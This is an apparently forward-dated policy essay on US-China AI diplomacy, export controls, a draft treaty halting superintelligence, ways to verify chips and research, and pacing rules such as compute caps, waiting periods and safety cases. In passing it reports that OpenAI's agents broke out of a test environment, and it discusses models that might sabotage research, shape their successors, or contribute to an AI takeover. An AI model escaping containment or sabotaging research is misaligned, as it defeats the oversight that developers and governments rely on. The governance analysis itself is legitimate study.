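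Trump and Xi met again on November 19, for about an hour, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the mood was warm but disputes over AI chips remained. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

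The main AI result was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding goes further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

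None of these agreements limits how capable AI may become. They are narrow agreements of the kind Amodei expected China to accept most readily. The incident channel could still make a later agreement easier to reach. If each side reports its accidents and the other does not exploit them, both gain some evidence that the other keeps its word. An accident could also convince doubtful leaders that their own engineers might lose control of an AI system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

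### How far ahead is the United States?

To slow down without falling behind China, the United States would need to know how long its lead is. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from about 4 to 14 months.

That estimate predates the models of autumn 2026, and the gap may have changed since. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so a comparison of public models may understate their lead. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled also suggests that the lead is growing. If the American frontier moved at double speed for a year while Chinese developers continued at the old rate, a seven-month lag would become nine and a half months. The difference in capability would grow much more, from seven months of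 progress at the old rate to nineteen.

But Chinese developers can also use AI to speed up their research, and they learn from American models through distillation. Theft could erase the American lead much faster, because a spy who copied the weights of the best American model would give China that model at once, though not the computing power to make full use of it. A reasonable estimate of the lead in December 2026 is six months to a year, but it could easily be off by several months.

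The lead in chips is probably longer. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", although he is defending a policy that depends on that lead.

A country's lead limits how far it can delay AI development before a rival catches up. With a seven-month lead, and China continuing at full speed, American companies could stop completely for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen. Either way, they would lose seven months of progress before China caught up.

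### Slowing a rival without its consent

Export controls can lengthen the lead. The United States requires a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China and restricts exports of the machines used to make them. This leaves Chinese developers with less computing power for training and experiments. Unlike a treaty, the controls don't require China's agreement, but they depend on cooperation from the few other countries that make the machines.

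In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy, with a license, was the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build up its own chip industry. Chinese developers had got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. A rule that took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met, is meant to close that gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

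The Beijing company Moonshot makes some of China's best models. It expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would make six months of progress in a year. A company that started seven months behind the American frontier would then be thirteen months behind, even if the frontier moved no faster than before. But Moonshot may keep some of that computing power, and a company has an incentive to exaggerate the harm from a rule it dislikes.

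On December 3, Congress was considering stricter chip export controls as part of the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Members of this Congress had earlier introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January must be reintroduced.

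Export controls slow only the rival, so they do not limit AI as a whole unless the leader uses the extra time to slow down too. They could also make an agreement harder to reach. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a bigger gap makes a pause easier for the leader to accept and harder for the country behind. But China might agree to a limit in return for chips, which the model does not consider. The United States would then have to be willing to trade away the controls.

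### Three strategies

| | First step | If China will not agree | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow American companies and keep chip controls | Slow down by no more than the lead | A year or so of extra safety work is enough |
| AI Futures Project | Pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate | Resume as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China | China may respond to an American pause |
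| White House | Stay ahead and agree with China on narrow risks | Stay ahead | American companies can control what they build |

Amodei's plan requires the least from China. The strong chip controls he argued for in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) make his plan to slow down more practical, because they lengthen the United States' lead and so add to the time available. The plan would fail if safety work needed much more time than the lead provides. Lifland thinks it does, and concludes that the United States probably cannot make the risk very small without China's cooperation.

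The AI Futures Project would therefore have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it was serious. The Cold War provides evidence for and against the idea that going first persuades a rival. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. But negotiators had been working on a ban for about five years, and an earlier informal moratorium had ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, whereas an AI training run is much harder to recognize from outside.

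If China kept going, a three-month American pause would use up perhaps a quarter to a half of the American lead. Three months is probably too short to complete a treaty from scratch, but long enough to learn whether China would start serious negotiations. If China refused, the project's fallback plan would still be available.

The White House's position makes sense if the danger comes mainly from other countries. Bessent calls a technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and better American models can help find and fix software flaws before attackers use them. But a lead offers no protection if American companies lose control of their own systems. Those companies would build the most dangerous systems first, and OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test environment that summer.

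## Could a limit be checked and enforced?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was complying. Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons program under a treaty with no inspections, so neither government is likely to accept a promise alone. Each would also want to know how it could respond if the other cheated.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed plans. It contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers could build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist yet.

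### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the treaty and initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate inspections and update the detailed rules, subject to a veto by either country. The main rules depend on how much compute a training run uses:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve |
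| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |

For further training of models that already exist, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are very low. The LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that frontier models in 2026 took about 10^27 FLOP to train, a thousand times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and better methods keep increasing what a given amount of training can achieve. People could keep using existing models.

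The treaty measures clusters of chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. Monitors would track each new AI chip from the factory to its data center, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

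The treaty would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods that work outside monitored facilities, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues outline a gradual start in which the United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their data centers, and notify each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate the limits and test ways to check them before bringing the full treaty into force. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps, but the two governments have not announced any exchange of information about chips or training runs.

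### Finding the chips

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Where each new chip goes | Chips made before tracking began | Needs access more than new technology |
| Sales records | Who bought existing chips | Smuggled chips | Usable now |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Chips without the feature | Needs more secure chips |
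| Satellites and power data | Large data centers | Small ones, and what the chips are doing | Usable now |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site holds | Sites nobody suspects | Usable now, with permission |
| Rerunning declared work | False records | Undeclared chips | Needs development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and research | Projects whose staff stay silent | Usable now |

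New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine essential to producing these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that monitoring this supply chain is feasible, and that governments could halt production if monitoring failed. China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to monitor.

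Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. *Introducing Plan A*, which explains the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, estimates that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

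Chips could also help report their location. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that this would probably require better protection for the secret key that identifies each chip. The proposed Chip Security Act would require some check of this kind for exported chips.

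Governments can use satellites to look for data centers in other countries without permission. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software analyzing satellite images recognized every data center above that size in the sample, but none of the smaller ones. Inspectors can use electricity records to find buildings that use a lot of power day and night, but these include smelters and paper mills as well as data centers.

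Inspectors who get inside a building can easily tell whether it is a data center. The draft treaty provides for up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. This is a serious flaw, because they are the two countries that most need to check on each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although no member has ever requested one. China and the United States would also gather their own intelligence on each other, which the other could not veto.

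### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who have found a data center still need to know whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. The operator could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that captures the data passing between machines and commits the operator to a record before inspectors choose their sample.

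Random samples can catch even a small amount of cheating. If 1 percent of the records were false and inspectors reran 300 records chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false record would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. With 100 records it would be about 63 percent. This assumes that rerunning a false record always exposes it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that if governments made a serious effort, they could be checking compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years. To check, someone has to rerun the data center's work on computers that won't leak the operator's code. One scheme in the report requires purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides have verified.

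A simpler method would limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Chips usually exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slower connections would let a data center serve customers but make training very inefficient. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But reinforcement learning is harder to separate from ordinary use, because much of that training consists of running the model.

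Most of this equipment has only been proposed. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power.

### What people can reveal

People who work on a secret project may reveal violations that monitoring equipment doesn't detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes methods that rely on personnel as potentially the most readily available, since whistleblowers don't need new technology. The draft treaty would forbid retaliation against informants and offer asylum to them and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also suggests paying informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

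But large groups can keep a secret for a long time. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons program for almost two decades. Whistleblowing would also work better in some countries than in others. An American engineer could go to a newspaper, but a Chinese engineer would probably be imprisoned for it. The United States might therefore learn less about China from whistleblowers than China learned about the United States.

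### Why research is harder to check

The draft treaty restricts research as well as hardware because better methods would let developers do more under a cap on training compute.

AI research can be very hard to detect. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. The treaty would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find them all. Inspectors would still have two advantages. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, and only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier.

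Scher catalogs 28 measures for checking or supporting a ban on research, and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. For known AI companies, Scher favors having an AI system read their code and flag forbidden research, so that inspectors see only the relevant findings. Inspectors could also review training runs in monitored data centers for unfamiliar methods. That would make it hard to use a secret discovery on the largest clusters, even if nobody had caught the researchers who made it. Interviews and signed statements from employees could start soon, but several of the automated checks need years of development.

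The law would also deter people directly. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

The draft treaty is probably harder to verify today than when it was written, because AI can now do more of the research itself. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through ordinary use. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents could finish many research tasks on their own. Inspectors would now have to check what people ask models to do, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. A secret project would also need fewer employees, so fewer people could inform on it.

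The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make research visible instead of banning most of it. Rivals would then know about each other's advances, which would reduce their fear of falling behind. But people working on a secret project could read the same research.

### How large could a secret project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the top of that range would be difficult. The million or so unaccounted-for chips set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden site, but running them all in one place would take about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

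Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, assuming that the chips run at half their maximum speed. A run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2026, would take a thousand times as long:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Draft's target for registering the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
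| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |

Under most of the targets, inspectors would register a cluster at about the time it could first finish a forbidden run. The two-year target for the smallest clusters conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty's text.

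A hidden site with 10,000 chips could break the treaty in little more than a day, but it would need more than three years to train a model on the scale of the 2026 frontier. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) sets a goal of finding hidden sites within two years. That would be soon enough to interrupt the project with 10,000 chips, but one with 100,000 would have finished training 20 months earlier. Both training times assume that the project starts from nothing and that methods do not improve. A government that already had a frontier model could get further in the same time.

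Inspectors would also have less time to detect secret work the longer a pause lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused AI development, one of them six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level, longer than its original lag because it gets less help from the leader's advances as it catches up. But the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the same country would need only 5.7 months.

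With less time to respond, the leader has to spend more on monitoring to catch a violation before it is too late. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the two countries would have no reason to start if it cost twice as much.

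These dates depend on assumptions, such as computing power doubling every six months, so they are not forecasts. But they do support the draft treaty's provision to let the Executive Council limit chip production. Estimates of secret projects are uncertain in general. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says its own team had differing intuitions about them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that no conventional intelligence tool would be enough against a determined government, but several methods together could reveal its secret work.

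### Chips and enriched uranium

Supporters of an AI treaty often point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Advanced chips and enriched uranium are both physical goods that only a few specialized plants can make, so inspectors can count them and track them from the source. Both have peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency lets countries run reactors in return for inspections, and the draft treaty would let them run AI models on similar terms. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, so continuous large-scale monitoring is possible.

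Inspectors can learn less from a chip than from uranium, which weakens the comparison with nuclear arms control. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons typically need about 90 percent, and a laboratory can measure the difference. A chip is the same whether it is used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. The compute needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. And a country that steals a model, unlike one that steals a bomb, can make as many copies as its chips can run.

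In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the sites Iraq had declared but missed its secret nuclear program. In 1997 the agency approved stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept the rules. An AI treaty would need to give inspectors similar powers from the start, because a country might need only months to gain a decisive advantage.

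### What could the others do about a violation?

Under the draft treaty, a country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centers, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review such attacks but would not have to approve them first.

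These penalties would be most credible against smaller countries, which would depend on the treaty's leaders for chips, and much less credible against the leaders themselves. The council decides unanimously, so it could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's consent. If one cheated, the other could still attack, at the risk of war, or resume its own AI development. Resuming is the more believable threat and is what deters cheating in Gan's model, but it works only if the violation is discovered in time. Hoffman's review linked enforcement to better treaty results, but this treaty's enforcement would be weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

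A country could also leave openly. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving. A government leaving in order to race would have little reason to comply. North Korea kept building nuclear weapons after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite United Nations sanctions.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that would permanently disable the chips in each other's data centers, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licenses. Either would make cheating much less useful. But both countries would have to let a rival shut down computers that their economies depend on.

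### What inspection would cost

AI companies would have to show inspectors their most valuable secrets. For a training run between the two main thresholds, a developer would have to hand over all of its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, but they could remember what they saw. Governments have a similar worry. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less secure. For example, inspections that reveal where a country keeps its chips could also show a rival where to bomb.

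Private citizens would barely notice the chip rules. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that Plan A's rules would apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centers, and compares them to the regulation of foods such as eggs or milk. This is a good answer to people who fear that limiting chips would require a world dictatorship. Scher and colleagues defend their research restrictions partly as a way to avoid monitoring home computers, which could eventually become dangerous if AI methods kept improving.

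Restrictions on research would intrude much further into people's lives. Governments might interview researchers, track where they work, monitor their work computers and review their papers before publication. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone comes up with it. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb. A ban on AI research would raise the same question for a much larger field.

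Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, possibly fewer than a dozen people, could have unmatched power. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near and its builders can control it, but weaker if superintelligence is decades away, since governments would have the new powers in the meantime.

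The measures also differ greatly in how much they intrude. Scher considers whistleblower programs minimally invasive, and they are among the measures governments could start soonest. Automated code review could protect trade secrets by alerting a person only when it found a likely violation, but inspectors would first need to show that it was reliable and that companies could not fool it.

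## How much time would each kind of limit buy?

Inspections are worthwhile only if the limit they enforce delays dangerous AI by a useful amount. Some of the most specific estimates of that delay come from the AI Futures Project, which built a mathematical model to forecast when AI will automate its own development and now uses the model to test proposed limits.

The model's inputs are labor and computing power. A company uses its chips to train AI systems, test new methods, and run AI agents that do research alongside its human staff. This research raises software efficiency, the capability the company gets from each training operation.

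The project's model includes the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement, but it also assumes that new methods become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In simplified form,

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ S^β

where S is the efficiency reached so far and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, research effort has to double to keep up the same growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled. Progress accelerates if AI adds effort faster than that. Once AI does most of the research, experiments matter more in the model than labor does, because even a million AI researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

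### Waiting periods

The AI Futures Project estimates delays to two milestones: the Superhuman AI Researcher, which fully automates AI research, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland published the median results on December 1, 2026. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks.

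A simple example shows why these delays differ from the length of the wait. Suppose each new model takes 12 months of research at today's speed, and each one doubles the speed of research once the company may use it. The table gives the months needed to build four models in a row:

| Model | No wait | Two-month wait | Six-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 6 | 7 | 9 |
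| Third | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Total | 22.5 | 25.5 | 30 |

A two-month wait delays the company by only one month per model, because it keeps working at half speed during the wait. These delays add up across models, so later milestones are delayed more. Tripling the wait to six months raises the total delay from 3 months to 7.5.

Lifland's estimates are medians of wide distributions. One important input, how much extra experiments speed up progress, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The estimates also assume that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could keep using minor upgrades during the wait, or improve its models in steps that are each too small to count.

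*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests a longer wait, with companies allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback loop and delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to its own goals.

### Why one late training run matters so little

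Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is three times as long as its 14-day wait, but Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because it affects one training run instead of every new frontier model.

Suppose a company starts a 90-day pretraining run 42 days late. During the delay, its researchers keep improving their methods at a rate that would triple training efficiency in a year. After 42 days, training is about 13 percent more efficient, so the run takes 79 days instead of 90, and the new model arrives 31 days late.

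During those 31 days, the company does research with its previous model. If the new one would have made research 10 percent faster, the company gets 31 days of work done instead of 34, so it ends up about 3 days behind. If the new model would have doubled research speed, the company ends up about 15 days behind. Stopping all research for 42 days would put it about 42 days behind.

These figures are illustrative and leave out the experiments the company could run on the idle chips. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. But even a delay several times longer than the estimate would be short compared with six weeks.

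### Capping research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a research compute cap like the one in California's SB 27. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up a more lasting regime.

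Larsen and Dean give an example of how a company might divide its computing power with and without a limit, in this case one of about 20 percent:

| Use | No limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1 or 2 percent serves customers whose conversations the company then uses for training.

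A formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough check on how much such a cap would slow research. In it, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. A cut from 64 to 15 percent leaves a company with 23 percent of its former research compute. If labor stayed the same, progress would run at 0.23^0.45, or about 52 percent of its former speed. But AIs that do research also run on chips that count toward the cap, so the cap could also reduce labor. If labor fell as much as compute, progress would run at 23 percent of its former speed. A year under the cap would therefore produce roughly six to nine months less software progress than a year without it.

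Tadepalli also uses the formula to reinterpret METR's finding that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Once Tadepalli accounts for those chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If that is right, a cap on research compute would restrict one of the main causes of the acceleration.

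A percentage cap allows more research compute as a company buys chips. If the company's total computing power doubled every six months, it would have its original amount of research compute back in a little over a year, though still only a quarter of what it would have had without the cap. The biggest company would also keep its advantage over smaller ones. A cap on the absolute amount wouldn't rise as the company bought chips. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests setting one at 10 percent of a company's computing power at the end of 2026.

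To check a cap, auditors would need to know what every chip was doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a longer version of the proposal, would have companies log and classify each job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Companies could still cheat by renting chips elsewhere or by labeling capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If a company under a 15 percent cap used another 6 percent of its computing power for hidden research, its real share would be 21 percent, two-fifths more than the law allowed.

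Honest companies would also have trouble with the line between capability research and safety research. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it improves safety too. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably does both, so a strict cap would hold back some of the safety work that the delay was supposed to make time for.

Waiting periods need much the same monitoring. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any such rule by using unmonitored chips. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as similarly good or slightly better than waiting periods. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect once AI does most of the research. They would combine the two, but would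 settle for whichever proved much easier to pass.

Companies could also give more computing power to safety research without slowing capability research, by taking it from customers. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If development at full speed had a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting customers' computing power to safety research early on would cut the chance to 51 percent. A 25 percent chance would fall to 14 percent. Under the best rule Gan tested, also cutting capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. These estimates depend on how quickly extra safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured for systems near human level, and a 51 percent chance of catastrophe is still a strong reason to slow down.

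### Blocking models that lack matching safety

Amodei would rather have the government block models that cross a capability threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. A rule based on this idea would stop only models with inadequate safeguards, whereas a research cap slows careful and careless companies equally.

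Such a rule also rewards safety work, because a company with better safeguards can move on sooner. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors. If a company had to keep the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster below 1 percent a month, for example, it would have a reason to choose a safer algorithm even if that algorithm was only a tenth as efficient. But 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year, so the number in the rule would matter a great deal.

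The developer would usually have to present a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough to train or use. The delay could range from nothing, if the reviewers accept the first argument, to many years, if no argument satisfies them. A safety-case rule therefore can't be given a figure comparable to Lifland's estimates for waiting periods.

Westover of the AI Futures Project thinks companies and governments should not rely on safety cases yet. Westover compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be slower than expected. A thief could also use dangerous methods a company developed, even if the company never builds the dangerous model itself. Amodei's version partly addresses theft, since it requires better security as well as better safety. Regulators could also allow for slow braking by setting the threshold well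 before the point of danger.

Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers could respond by blocking every such model, which would turn the rule into a halt. Westover instead expects them to approve the models, because companies would press hard for approval and reviewers would have no agreed standard for refusing it. Companies would then carry on much as before, but with official approval.

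| | Waiting period | Research compute cap | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Using new models for AI research | Computing power for capability research | Models without a convincing safety argument |
| Estimated delay | About 2 months to automated AI research, for a 60–90 day wait | About a year to the intelligence explosion, for a 15% cap | Anything from none to many years |
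| When it has most effect | Once AI does much of the research | Immediately | When a model nears a dangerous level |
| What inspectors must judge | Which models did which work | Which work improves capabilities | Whether the argument is sound |
| Easiest way around it | Many small upgrades | Mislabeled research | Lenient reviewers |

Caps and waiting periods are more dependable than safety cases for slowing AI in 2027, because an auditor can check computing power more easily than an argument. But a cap provides no way to decide when to lift it. Someone will eventually have to judge whether a more capable system is safe enough. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block models, even though it will sometimes judge badly.

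### What should a limit measure?

A rule that applies above a certain capability needs a way to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed using pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

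Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct next piece of text a 37 percent chance at a loss of 0.99 and a 47 percent chance at 0.76. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

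Loss has kept tracking progress while many tests have become too easy to be useful. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of problems with using loss as a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

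| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, which created the original index, found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 22 points is about 19 months of progress. A limit at a loss of 0.90 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, which was less capable.

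The same limit would barely have affected OpenAI's progress for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, so nearly all of OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came from stages of training after pretraining. Pretraining is now improving quickly again, so a limit adopted today would restrict progress more.

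*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. So if loss had stayed the same, progress would have continued at about 52 percent of its usual speed, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. By this estimate, a two-year limit on loss would delay progress by about one year. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models.

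Even one year may be too much to expect, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Suppose capability rises by 14 points a year, half from pretraining and half from everything else. A limit that stops all gains from pretraining leaves 7 points a year. If companies then move people and chips to reinforcement learning and raise the gain to 10 points a year, the limit removes only 4 of the original 14. A two-year limit would then cause a delay of about 7 months (24 × 4/14).

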